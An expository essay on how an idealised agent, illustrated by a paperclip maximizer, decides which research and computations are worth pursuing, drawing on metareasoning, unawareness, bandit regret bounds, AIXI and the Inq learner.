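An agent can also use metareasoning, which is reasoning about which thoughts or inquiries are worthwhile. *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out a version in which the agent has some current beliefs and can either carry out a computation that changes them or stop and act. It should stop when no computation has a positive value. If the agent will act straight after a computation, the value of that computation is the value of the information it produces, minus the computation's cost.

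The agent is now learning from its own calculations, but its own thoughts may not be easier to predict than the outside world. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) notes that the part of a mind that controls thinking may be unable to observe everything going on in perception and memory, and has to infer it from the signals it gets.

One computation can make a later one more useful, so calculating its exact value would require considering every sequence of computations that could follow. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, avoid this by valuing each computation as though it were the last. Their program for the board game Othello used this shortcut and soundly beat a program using alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, but Russell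 and Wefald's examined significantly fewer of them.

They also showed that the shortcut doesn't always work. Suppose machine A makes 100 clips. Machine B makes 180 if two parts both fit and nothing if either doesn't, and each part independently has an even chance of fitting. B's expected output is 45 clips. If the agent calculates that the first part fits, B's expected output rises only to 90, so the agent would still choose A. Checking just one part therefore can't change the agent's choice, and an agent that looks only one step ahead won't check either. But there is a one in four chance that both parts fit, and B would then make 80 more clips than A. If each check reduces output by 1 clip, an agent that checks the second part only when the first one fits gains 18.5 clips on average.

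If its estimates are right, an agent using the shortcut may stop thinking too soon, but it never keeps thinking when it would do better to act. Stopping too soon is the better mistake for a robot outside a room with a bomb in it, but a bad one in mathematics, where hundreds of steps may be useless until the last one completes the proof. The shortcut doesn't remove the regress either. The Othello program estimates what each step of its search is worth, but not whether the estimate is worth making. Its designers settled that in advance by making the estimates require little computation.

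### Starting from what a plan lacks

An agent can use satisficing and metareasoning to decide when to stop, but R2D1's problem was where it started. Ram and Leake proposed starting from the task in *A Framework for Goal-Driven Learning*, presented at a 1994 symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In their framework, a learner records its reasoning as it attempts a task. If it gets stuck, it checks the record to find out why, sets a goal of learning what was missing, and chooses a way to learn it.

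One example is someone who has $500 to spend on a stereo but knows nothing about stereos. They need to learn what to buy and where to buy it, and each question may lead to others. They might ask a friend, read reviews or take a stereo apart, depending on their time and skill. If they can't find out now, they can remember the question and why they needed the answer, then return to it when they meet an expert at a party. Sometimes a learner already has the knowledge but fails to recall it, and needs to reorganize its memory instead.

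For a paperclip maximizer, the search could start when a piece of wire snaps in the bending machine. The agent notices that it doesn't know why the steel has become brittle, so it looks for books about brittle steel. It never lists books on the history of hymn tunes as ones to ignore, because nothing leads it to think of hymn tunes.

The method can fail badly if the first mistake is fatal, as it was for R1. Ram and Leake also let an anticipated problem or a surprising success prompt learning, but anticipation would have helped R1 only if it had suspected that something was wrong with its plan. They point out that a wholly goal-driven reasoner would notice only what it was already looking for, so they expect some learning to happen without a specific goal. Without such learning, an agent whose machine reliably made 100 clips an hour might never find out that another process could make 10,000.

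### Screening a thousand papers

An agent that knows what it is looking for may still find many papers that seem relevant. Suppose a search for work on brittle steel turns up 1,000 papers, of which ten are useful, each worth 300 clips. Reading a paper leaves the agent with 10 fewer clips, and reading an abstract leaves it with 1 fewer. Going by the abstracts, the agent picks 90 per cent of the useful papers and 5 per cent of the rest.

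| Policy | Papers read in full | Useful papers found | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read everything | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | −7,000 |
| Read abstracts first | 58.5 | 9 | 1,585 | +1,115 |

The agent that reads the abstracts misses one useful paper in ten on average. Going back for it would be a mistake, because the agent would have to read up to about 940 papers, at 10 clips each, to find something worth 300 clips. Before subtracting the 10 clips for reading it, a paper the agent picked out is worth about 46 clips on average, and one it passed over is worth about a third of a clip.

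The agent doesn't need to know exactly how many useful papers the abstracts miss. If the other numbers stay the same, reading abstracts first is worthwhile as long as they reveal more than about 52 per cent of the useful papers. The agent might well know from earlier searches that they do. To find the exact number, it would have to read every paper it passed over. Even reading a sample of 100 would lose it 1,000 clips, and nine times out of ten the sample would contain no useful paper.

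The agent could also use titles to decide which abstracts to read. Suppose reading each title reduces the net result by a twentieth of a clip, and the agent keeps 95 per cent of the useful papers and 30 per cent of the rest. If its errors in judging titles are unrelated to its errors in judging abstracts, the net result rises to about 1,975 clips. The agent now finds only 8.55 useful papers on average, but it reads about 307 abstracts instead of 1,000.

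The agent is still looking at every title, much as R2D1 looked at every implication. If the same ten useful papers were among a million, the agent would lose 50,000 clips by reading the titles and gain only 3,000 from the papers. It would need an index that took it straight to the promising papers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that a search engine can find every page containing both "banana" and "mandolin", among billions, in a fraction of a second, but adds that this doesn't explain how anyone would work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant. In the case of the brittle steel, the agent can work out what to search for from the broken wire.

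### How much of the world to model

An agent that ignores most things still needs a model of its surroundings to predict the effects of its actions. Grimm, Barreto, Singh and Silver (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a model can leave things out without making the agent's plans worse. They start with a set of policies (ways of choosing actions) and a set of value functions (ways of scoring states). A model is value equivalent to the real environment if, for every policy and value function in those sets, the immediate reward plus the average score of the next state is the same in the model as in the environment.

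Suppose a mill receives steel in red, blue or green wrapping, and the colour doesn't affect how many paperclips the steel will make. If the colours are equally common, a model that always predicts red will be wrong about the colour two times in three, but it can still predict the number of paperclips perfectly. Grimm and colleagues argue that the same principle underlies several successful programs, including MuZero, which learned to play chess and Go with a model that predicts what matters for choosing moves rather than reproducing the whole board.

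Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *General agents contain world models*. They consider agents that can achieve a wide range of goals, including goals with many steps, in an environment whose state they can observe and whose rules don't change. They prove that if such an agent doesn't fail too often, its choices are enough to work out how likely each action is to lead to each result. The agent must therefore contain that information in some form, even if nobody designed it to have a model.

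The proof works by giving the agent a choice of goals. Suppose a wire press sometimes jams. The agent can aim for either at most k jams in 100 runs or more than k. A capable agent will choose whichever is more likely, and its first move can reveal which one that is. If it switches goals when k is around 20, the press probably jams about 20 per cent of the time. Longer goals give more precise estimates. The argument doesn't work for agents that are only good at goals one step ahead, because their choices reveal too little about the probabilities.

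The two results are compatible because what an agent needs to know depends on the goals it might have. With one goal, it needs only the distinctions that affect that goal, so it can treat red and green wrapping as the same. If it might also have to collect green wrapping, or avoid red, it has to know how often each arrives. Grimm and colleagues find that fewer models qualify as one adds policies and value functions, until only a perfect model is left.

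A paperclip maximizer has a single final goal, but it may have very many instrumental goals, such as repairing presses, buying steel and bargaining with suppliers. Each of these can make new distinctions matter, so an ambitious paperclip maximizer might need to know far more about the world than its final goal suggests. It still wouldn't need to examine everything, since a single fact about how steel behaves when heated applies to any number of pieces of wire.

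Value equivalence also doesn't tell an agent in advance which distinctions it can drop. It may have to track the wrapping's colour for a while before it can conclude that the colour makes no difference. The supplier might later start using green for a more brittle grade of steel. An agent that had stopped recording colours wouldn't see why its wire was snapping, but it would notice it was making fewer clips than its model predicted, and could start looking for the cause.

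## Radio waves, and other things nobody was looking for

An agent that has stopped recording the colour of its wrapping still has the concept of colour and can start recording it again. In 1800 nobody could have decided to start recording radio waves, because nobody had thought of them. In another LessWrong discussion from 2013, one commenter asked how a paperclip maximizer that knew nothing about electricity, magnetism or the nature of light would choose its research, and what would ensure that it eventually came across radio.

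This commenter thought the maximizer would simulate copies of itself with different fundamental motivations to learn how its own thinking worked. Another replied that people found radio waves and X-rays by noticing things they couldn't explain while studying something else, then examining them until they could, rather than by experimenting blindly. To the second commenter, the simulations seemed more like spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a collider for protein molecules, when existing physics predicts much the same result as colliding any other atoms at that speed.

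On this view, the agent can screen research without knowing what it will find. It should look where its models fail, and save its resources where those models already predict the result with confidence. The first commenter answered that the maximizer did have something to explain: why it wasn't more efficient. This shows a weakness in the test, since almost anything has some feature that an agent can't fully explain, and the agent still has to judge which puzzles are worth its time.

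### What Hertz and Röntgen had to go on

Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays fits the reply well. In November 1895 he was passing electricity through a glass tube covered with black cardboard when he noticed a fluorescent screen glowing some distance away. The rays he was studying travel only a few centimetres through air, so they couldn't have reached the screen. He spent about seven weeks investigating the cause of the glow, and within months doctors were using X-rays to look at broken bones.

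Radio waves fit less well. In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell published a theory implying that electrical disturbances travel through space as waves, at the speed of light. Heinrich Hertz wanted to test this theory against its rivals, and in 1887 and 1888 he produced such waves with one spark gap and detected them with another. The theory had predicted the waves before anyone knowingly observed them, so he wasn't explaining a mysterious signal. But he also needed some luck. He had considered a related test in 1879 and given up because he expected the effect to be too small. He returned to the problem after noticing in 1886 that discharging one coil made sparks jump in another.

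An agent can therefore use theories as well as anomalies to screen research. From a theory like Maxwell's, it can work out what to build and what to look for. An anomaly like Röntgen's shows only that the agent's model is missing something, but investigating it may lead to things that no theory has predicted.

Neither method would have taken an agent from complete ignorance to radio in one step. Hans Christian Ørsted noticed in 1820 that an electric current moves a compass needle, Michael Faraday and others studied the connection, Maxwell explained it, and Hertz tested the explanation. Each of them could do this without foreseeing radio, as long as they saw that the next question was worth asking. A paperclip maximizer could proceed in the same way. It would have no guarantee of reaching radio, but no way of choosing research can provide the guarantee that the original question requires.

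The protein collider is a bad experiment, but partly because it would take so many resources. In 1909 Ernest Marsden, a student in Manchester, checked whether a metal surface would send alpha particles back towards their source. Ernest Rutherford, who had suggested the test, didn't expect it to. About one particle in 8,000 came back, which led Rutherford to the atomic nucleus. Suppose an agent thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that its model is wrong about an experiment, and that finding this out would be worth 50,000 clips. The experiment is then worth 50 clips, so the agent should run it if that means giving up 10 clips, but not if it means giving up a million.

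### The stories that nobody tells

Stories about great discoveries leave out most of what an agent would need to know to copy them. Some people saw the same anomalies and did nothing useful with them. William Crookes found that photographic plates stored near his tubes fogged, and reportedly complained to the manufacturer. In 1879, David Hughes picked up signals from a spark several hundred metres away, but visitors from the Royal Society told him that known effects explained the signals, and he didn't publish.

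Other people pursued anomalies that came to nothing. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of ray after seeing a small spark change in brightness, and many other scientists reported seeing its effects. In 1904 Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the experiment depended on, but Blondlot still reported seeing the rays.

Theories can mislead in the same way. Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict where astronomers would find Neptune, and they found it in 1846. He then attributed an irregularity in Mercury's orbit to another new planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for several decades, but it doesn't exist.

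An agent that learned only about Hertz, Röntgen and Neptune would greatly overestimate how often such research succeeds. It would get a better estimate by recording all its experiments, including the useless ones. That record would still omit the discoveries it missed, so it might underestimate what it could find by looking more carefully.

However, a missed discovery is often only delayed. In 1888 Oliver Lodge was detecting electromagnetic waves along wires, and he would probably have got further if Hertz hadn't published first. If several routes lead to the same discovery, an agent can neglect most of them and still reach it.

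### Meno's question and Arrow's buyer

Plato's dialogue *Meno* contains a much older version of the radio question. Socrates admits he doesn't know what virtue is but proposes to look for it. Meno asks how he can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as the dilemma that a person can't inquire into what he knows, because he has no need to, or into what he doesn't know, because he doesn't know what to look for.

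Plato answers that the soul is immortal and has already learned everything, so learning is remembering. To demonstrate this, Socrates asks an enslaved boy how long the sides of a square must be to double the area of a square with two-foot sides. The boy guesses four feet, then three, and finally agrees, with the help of more questions and a drawing, that they must be as long as the diagonal of the first square. Questioning might work for geometry, but it would not have led the boy to the speed of radio waves.

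Later in the dialogue, Socrates says that someone with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there as well as someone who knows the way. The philosopher Gail Fine finds a better answer in this part of Plato's account, which is that an inquirer can start with true beliefs and doesn't need knowledge. Herbert Simon gave another modern answer in 1976, arguing that to look for something, one needs a way to test candidates but not a procedure that is sure to find the right one. For example, a mathematician can look for an even number above two that isn't the sum of two primes, although nobody knows whether one exists.

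A paperclip maximizer always has a test of this kind, because it can check whether a change leads to more paperclips. It could recognise a useful discovery by its results even if it had never imagined anything like it. But the results may come late. If it had judged Hertz's apparatus by the number of paperclips made that week, it would have discarded the apparatus.

The economist Kenneth Arrow raised a similar problem about markets in a 1962 essay on invention. A buyer doesn't know what information is worth until they have it, but by then they have acquired it for nothing. This sounds much like whowhowho's premise that an agent can't know beforehand what knowledge is worth, except that Arrow's buyer may be able to estimate the value well enough to make an offer. For example, a seller who knows which of two steels is stronger can state the question, show how reliable their tests have been,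 and withhold the answer until the buyer pays.

The problem is worse when the buyer lacks the concept. Suppose the seller has discovered that coating wire with soap makes it easier to draw. If they ask "How much would you pay to know whether soap helps?", they give away most of what they are selling. They can instead ask to be paid by results, such as one of every ten extra clips the buyer makes.

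The buyer also can't learn much from what the seller leaves out. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) applies a model of growing awareness to this kind of disclosure. A buyer may treat silence about a defect as bad news, but won't notice the silence if they have never thought of the defect.

### A place for what the agent has not thought of

Unawareness means having no concept of a possibility, which differs from thinking it improbable. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) calls it a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and shows how the difference appears in an agent's choices. An agent certain that there are no radio waves gives full weight to their absence and none to their existence, while an agent unaware of them gives no weight to either.

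The usual calculation of the value of information covers only the results and options that the agent can conceive of. Suppose an experiment with sparks costs 5 clips, and the only benefit the agent can imagine is a one in 100 chance of a better weld worth 200 clips. It values the experiment at 2 clips and doesn't run it. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance of discovering radio, and radio would be worth 20,000 clips, the experiment is actually worth 22 clips. The agent left radio out of its calculation because it couldn't conceive of it, not because it judged radio to be unlikely or useless.

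An agent can account for such discoveries with what the philosopher Abner Shimony called a catch-all hypothesis, that the truth is something the agent has not thought of. Suppose one in 1,000 similar experiments in its records revealed something useful that it had no concept of, worth 20,000 clips on average. It can then add 20 clips to the value of the experiment with sparks, without knowing what it might find.

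The catch-all also helps an agent respond to anomalies. Imagine an agent in Röntgen's laboratory that assigns a combined probability of 99 per cent to its known explanations and 1 per cent to the catch-all. The chance of seeing a screen glow is one in 10,000 under the known explanations and one in ten under the catch-all. After seeing the glow, the agent should be about 91 per cent confident that the cause is something new. Without the catch-all, it could only conclude that a known explanation had produced a very unlikely result.

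The figure of one in ten is the weak point. The hypothesis "something I haven't thought of" doesn't predict a glowing screen or anything else in particular, so the agent has to guess how well it fits the evidence. The figure of 20,000 clips is also uncertain, because the average may depend on one or two huge successes.

An agent can know that it is missing something without knowing what that thing is worth. *Partial Awareness* (2018) models agents that know two objects differ in some property without being aware of the property itself. Under one principle it considers, neutrality towards unawareness, an agent values two objects equally if it can't distinguish them by any property it is aware of. Under a weaker principle, the agent can value a quantum computer above an ordinary one without understanding exactly what makes a computer quantum. A neutral agent would see no reason to give anything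 up for an unknown advantage, so it needs something like a record of past surprises before the catch-all can guide its research.

### When a new concept arrives

An agent that learns a new concept has to fit it into its existing beliefs. Ordinary updating can't do this, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities the agent already had. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same.

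Suppose a paperclip maximizer thinks its wire is snapping because of poor steel (60 per cent), cold (30 per cent) or a worn die (10 per cent). Then it learns that hydrogen can get into steel and make it brittle. If it gives hydrogen 20 per cent, the others fall to 48, 24 and 8 per cent. Poor steel is still twice as likely as cold. In symbols, for any two old events E and F, with π₀ for the agent's probabilities before and π₁ for those after:

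π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

Under this rule, a new idea needn't disrupt the agent's other beliefs. But the rule doesn't determine how much probability hydrogen should get, and it doesn't help the agent decide whether to look for new concepts.

*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) points out that an agent often learns something else when it discovers a new possibility. The report that introduces hydrogen might also show that the wire never got cold. The agent should then rule out cold, which leaves hydrogen at about 26 per cent, poor steel at 63 and the worn die at 11. It has followed reverse Bayesianism and then updated in the ordinary way, but comparing only its first and last beliefs would suggest that it broke the rule. A more general version of the rule avoids this by comparing only the old possibilities that are still open, so poor steel must remain six times as likely as a worn die.

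Becoming aware of a possibility can also be evidence for it. If an engineer looks at the broken wire and mentions hydrogen, that suggests she has seen signs of it.

### A truthful report that does damage

According to the standard theorem, free information never makes an agent expect to do worse. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that the actual value of such information can be negative for an agent that lacks some concepts, even if the agent has correct probabilities for everything it is aware of and understands its options and their payoffs. This can happen because what the agent is aware of varies with the facts, so its awareness is evidence about them, which the agent misinterprets.

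Here is a simple case of this kind of error. A delivery of steel is equally likely to come from furnace 1, 2 or 3. Process A makes 100 clips with steel from any furnace. Process B makes 240 clips with steel from furnace 2 and none with steel from the other two. B averages 80 clips, so without more information the agent runs A.

Now the supplier offers a free data sheet. If the steel is from furnace 1 or 2, the sheet has a note about phosphorus that rules out furnace 3. If the steel is from furnace 2 or 3, it has a note about sulphur that rules out furnace 1. The agent has never heard of either element and becomes aware of one only if the sheet mentions it.

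| Source of the steel | Notes on the sheet | What the agent concludes | Process it runs | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furnace 1 | Phosphorus | Furnace 1 or 2 | B | 0 |
| Furnace 2 | Phosphorus and sulphur | Furnace 2 | B | 240 |
| Furnace 3 | Sulphur | Furnace 2 or 3 | B | 0 |

With the sheet, the agent averages 80 clips instead of 100, although everything on the sheet is true. An agent that knew about both elements and how the supplier wrote its sheets would notice the missing note and average about 147 clips. Pettigrew's handkerchief case has the same structure, except that the agent there could avoid the loss by thinking about why it had received that answer. This agent can't notice that sulphur is missing from the sheet, because it has no concept of sulphur.

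The agent would probably make this mistake only a few times. After one delivery from furnace 2, it would know about both elements and would notice when either was missing. The danger is greatest in decisions it makes only once.

Information can also harm a whole group. Galanis (2016), in *The Value of Information in Risk-Sharing Environments with Unawareness*, considers risk-averse agents who have fully insured one another. In the standard theory, public information makes all such agents worse off, because nobody can insure against a loss that everyone already knows about. Galanis finds that this result can fail when agents are unaware of some things, because they misread what their own awareness reveals and some may then gain at the others' expense. He also finds that under conditional independence, public information again harms everyone. A paperclip maximizer that cares only about the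 expected number of clips has less need for insurance, but it might depend on suppliers who need it.

These results count against the idea that more knowledge is always better, but they don't support staying ignorant. In the example, the agent loses clips because it knows too little to interpret the sheet. A little more knowledge would turn the loss into a gain, but the agent can't tell this from what it already knows.

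### A budget for surprises

An agent can't examine every possibility, because it can't list the ones it has never thought of. It could read every book in the library and still not know whether it had missed the most important experiment, because it's possible that nobody has written about it. Unawareness may be the best argument for exhaustive search, since screening out what the agent has never thought of risks a loss it can't estimate, but even reading every book wouldn't remove that risk.

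The agent can estimate how often it comes across something new. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) considers an agent that samples objects but can't describe the ones it hasn't seen yet. It can still have beliefs about whether the next object will be the same as an earlier one or new. In one well-known rule, from the geneticist Warren Ewens, the chance of something new after n samples is θ/(n + θ), where a higher θ means a more varied world. The rule is also consistent with reverse Bayesianism, because finding a new kind of object doesn't change the relative chances of the old ones.

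Suppose θ is 5, each experiment uses 8 clips' worth of resources, and each new kind of effect is worth 200 clips on average. After 20 experiments, the next has a 20 per cent chance of showing something new, so it is worth 40 clips on average. After 120, the chance has fallen to 4 per cent, and the next experiment is worth 8 clips, which only covers the resources it uses. An agent that stops there will have found about 17 kinds of effect, for a net gain of about 2,360 clips. Another 120 experiments would reveal only three or four more kinds and leave it about 285 clips worse off. The chance of something new never reaches zero, so an agent that wanted to be sure of missing nothing would have to keep experimenting forever.

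The figures are only as reliable as the agent's records, and some discoveries make many others possible. If an experiment gives the agent a new instrument, its old records may be a poor guide to what the instrument will reveal, and it should be willing to put more resources into open-ended research. A maximizer with a very long future should also devote much more to it than one that must deliver its clips this week. In both cases, the agent should still compare open-ended research with its other options, and unawareness is no reason to put everything into research.

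The agent can also spend the budget selectively, starting with anomalies that keep coming back, untested predictions of its best theories, and easy checks of things it is nearly sure about, like the one Rutherford had Marsden do. It makes sense to keep a small part for experiments with no such justification, since the agent's ideas about where to look may be wrong. Hertz, for example, noticed while working on his waves that ultraviolet light affected his sparks. He spent some time on the effect, published what he had found and went back to the waves.

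Open-ended research can also bring harms nobody foresaw. Clarence Dally, who worked on X-rays for Thomas Edison, repeatedly exposed his hands to them and died of cancer in 1904. When an agent estimates what a surprise is worth, it should count the harmful surprises in its records as well as the useful ones, though those records can't include an accident that would have destroyed it.

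## A learner that must end up acting optimally

An agent can plan sensibly for surprises and still never make the discovery that matters most. An agent that won't accept this risk might want a guarantee that it will eventually act as well as one that knew its surroundings from the start. The exhaustive search argument depends on the assumption that a paperclip maximizer wants something like this, and there are theorems about what such a guarantee requires.

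### Two slot machines

The simplest case has two slot machines. One pays out 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but the agent doesn't know either figure. Pandora sees the whole prize when she opens a box, whereas one play of a slot machine reveals very little about how often it pays out. The agent therefore has to decide how often to return to the machine that looks worse.

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower limit on this in 1985, and *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a version for machines that either win or lose. The limit applies to any learner that does well whatever the two win rates are, meaning that its plays of the worse machine grow more slowly than any power of the total number of plays. If the worse machine has win rate p and the better one q, then over n plays the learner must play the worse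 machine, on average, at least about this many times:

ln(n) / kl(p, q), where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, kl(p, q), is small when the two machines produce similar results and are therefore hard to tell apart. For win rates of 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.0204. Dividing the logarithm of a million, about 13.8, by this number shows that the learner must play the worse machine roughly 677 times in a million plays. The table shows how this changes with the worse machine's win rate. The figures are rough because the limit is exact only as the number of plays grows without end.

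| Win rate of the worse machine | Plays of it in a million | Wins lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 677 | 68 |
| 0.59 | 66,500 | 665 |

The learner goes back to the worse machine more and more rarely, but it can never stop completely. With win rates of 0.5 and 0.6, it needs to play the worse machine only about 340 more times in the next 999 million plays.

*Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) explains why. A second pair of machines could be identical to the first except that the 0.5 machine wins slightly more than 60 per cent of the time. A learner that does well on every pair would have to play that machine nearly all the time when facing the second pair. If it has tried the machine only a few times, it can't tell which pair it is facing, so it has to keep collecting evidence. According to *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), researchers have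 found methods that come close to the limit, and some match it. This learner never stops investigating, but it spends almost none of its time doing so.

### Giving up on the better machine

An agent that only maximizes its own expected payoff may stop going back to options it has already tried. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild considered a seller who tries different prices to learn about demand and values later profits less than earlier ones. He showed that a seller with a finite set of prices might follow the best policy and still never learn everything about demand. Other economists later extended this result to wider ranges of choices.

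Suppose the agent knows that machine A wins half the time. Machine B is equally likely to be a good machine that wins 90 per cent of the time or a bad one that wins 10 per cent, and a win counts for 10 per cent less with each play the agent waits for it. The agent should try B first, since B's average win rate is also one half and the result will show which kind of machine B probably is. If B loses, the chance that it is good falls to 10 per cent, and the agent should play A from then on. Another play of B would probably lose, and even a win would only bring the chance back to one half.

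If B wins, the agent should keep playing it until its losses outnumber its wins. When B is the good machine, this happens one time in nine. The agent then plays A, the worse machine, forever, and it can't discover its mistake because playing A gives it no information about B.

The agent's reasoning is sound. When it gives up on B, it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B is good, and B is in fact good for 10 per cent of the agents that give up. A more patient agent would accept more losses before giving up, but as long as it discounts later wins at some fixed rate, it will still sometimes abandon a good machine.

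*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) describes a related bias called the hot stove effect. A learner that overestimates an option will keep choosing it and discover the error, but one that underestimates it will avoid it and may never find out. The paper shows that even among learners that update their beliefs by the rules of probability, most end up underestimating the option.

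### Worlds of any kind

Slot machines are very simple worlds, because playing them doesn't change them. AIXI, an idealized learner devised by Marcus Hutter, is meant for almost any world. At each step it acts, observes something and receives a reward between 0 and 1. For a paperclip maximizer, the reward might be the factory's hourly output as a fraction of its capacity.

AIXI considers every computable environment, meaning every world whose behaviour a computer program could work out, including the odds of random events. It gives more weight to environments with shorter programs and reduces the weight of those that predict badly. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it is a useful model of an agent with unlimited computing power.

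A learner is asymptotically optimal if its behaviour becomes, in the long run, as good as that of an agent that knew its environment from the start. Let V*(t) be the highest expected future reward available at step t, and V(t) the expected future reward under the learner's own policy. Both give less weight to later rewards. There is a strong and a weak version of the standard, and each must hold with probability 1 in every computable environment:

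Strong: V*(t) − V(t) shrinks to zero

Weak: the average of V*(k) − V(k) over all the steps so far shrinks to zero

Suppose a learner has worked out which slot machine is better but returns to the worse one at plays 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. It meets the weak standard, because these plays become a negligible share of the total, but not the strong one, because its shortfall on them never gets smaller. If it instead returned with probability 1/t at play t, the chance of a bad choice would shrink to zero, although it would never stop trying the worse machine altogether. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) report in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that no learner can meet the strong standard in every computable environment without some randomness of this kind.

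Both standards compare the learner with the best it could do from its present position. An agent that destroys itself on its first step, and gets no reward afterwards whatever it does, is therefore asymptotically optimal, as the same paper points out.

AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, because it may stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a simplified example, adapted here to paperclips. Machine A makes 50 clips an hour. Machine B makes none until some unknown hour, and 100 an hour from then on. The agent thinks there is an even chance that B will never work and a one in four chance that it works from the start, with smaller and smaller chances for later hours. The agent values clips 10 per cent less with each hour of delay.

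Trying B in the first hour, and using A from then on if B fails, is worth the equivalent of 58.75 clips an hour. Staying with A is worth 50, so the agent should explore. If it tries B at hour 100 and gets nothing, the chance that B will ever work is below 1 per cent, and another try would take an hour from using A. Trying again is then worth at most about 45.5 clips an hour, so the agent never tries B again. If B starts working at hour 1,000, the agent will keep using A and make half as many clips as it could.

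This agent stops exploring too soon to be asymptotically optimal, but at the right time according to its own beliefs. Cohen and colleagues think it would be reasonable for AIXI to behave this way.

### An inquisitive learner

The 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues introduces Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), a learner that does meet the strong standard. Like AIXI, it starts by treating every computable environment as possible and favours the simpler ones, and when it isn't exploring, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

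Inq measures how much it would learn from an observation by how far its beliefs would move, calculated as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its new beliefs and its old ones. In the earlier example, one play of slot machine B moves the chance that B is good from 50 per cent to either 90 or 10 per cent. Either way, the gain is about 0.53 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The agent can calculate how far it expects its beliefs to move, even though it can't predict the direction.

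At each step, Inq does the following:

1. For every length m, it finds the plan of m steps from which it expects to learn the most. Cohen and colleagues call this an expedition.
2. It also considers carrying on with expeditions that would have begun a few steps earlier.
3. It takes the next step of an expedition with a probability proportional to the information it expected from the whole expedition, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m + 1)).
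4. With the remaining probability, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

The maximum probability is 1 in 2 for a one-step expedition, 1 in 12 for two steps and 1 in 36 for three. Inq decides at each step whether to continue, so even at the maximum it has only a 1 in 46,656 chance of completing a particular three-step expedition. If Inq instead committed itself to long expeditions, its performance would drop sharply every time it began one, though deciding at each step seems wasteful.

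A simpler rule would fail in some environments. Suppose an agent explores with probability 1/t at hour t, and a furnace shows an unusual effect only at hours 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. After hour 1,000, the chance that the agent explores at any later hour in that sequence is below one in 500. Inq would do better because it explores when it expects to learn something.

Cohen and colleagues choose Inq's initial beliefs to have finite entropy, which means that its uncertainty about its environment is a finite number of bits. Their proof that Inq succeeds relies on this. If Inq kept expecting to learn some fixed amount from an expedition, it would keep having a fixed chance of completing one and would gain information without end, which is impossible because there is only a finite amount to gain. The expected gain from every expedition must therefore shrink to zero, and so must the probability of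 exploring. By then Inq can predict the results of any plan of a given length and choose the best one.

This guarantee mainly requires that the true environment is computable and that the agent doesn't become more and more farsighted over time. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that without the second condition, no learner could be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. No learner that meets this standard is computable, including Inq.

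Inq screens topics in advance, but by how much it expects to learn rather than by how many paperclips the knowledge would help it make. It wouldn't reread a book whose contents it could already predict. It might well read the history of hymn tunes before the manual on wire drawing, if it expected to learn more from the history about the kind of world it was in. Cohen and colleagues think people are inquisitive in much the same way, since we often look into something without seeing how it would help.

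Inq's way of exploring comes from a knowledge-seeking agent that Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter described in 2013. That agent always chooses the action from which it expects to learn the most about its environment. Information is its final goal, so it has a reason to investigate anything it can learn from, whether or not the knowledge is useful. It wouldn't keep observing random noise, because further tosses of a coin it knows to be fair would give it no information about which environment it is in. Inq, by contrast, spends a shrinking share of its time exploring and the rest collecting reward.

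### Curiosity and the cat

Many results about learning assume that an agent can always get back to where it was. The real world may contain traps, states from which an agent can never recover what it has lost. Cohen and colleagues (2020) asked what happens to an asymptotically optimal learner when it can fall into one.

Their main theorem is about a learner that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings rewards that stay close to the maximum for ever (the No Heaven Assumption). Under these conditions, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event remains accessible if the agent keeps finding itself in some recognisable situation where following a fixed procedure would cause the event with at least some minimum probability, however small.

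One such event is the agent's destruction, which will happen if it stays accessible. If it becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. A person can do themselves serious harm with a pen, so an agent in the real world that had lost every such opportunity would be able to do very little. The word would be wrong for a chess program, which can't destroy itself anyway.

To see how the proof works, suppose an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment presses a red button in a factory five times and never again. There is a computable environment exactly like the real one, except that a sixth press would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that press, so it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both environments. In the imaginary one, it is always one press away from the best possible future but never presses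 the button, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption. The agent must therefore press the button a sixth time, and by the same argument a seventh, and so on without end.

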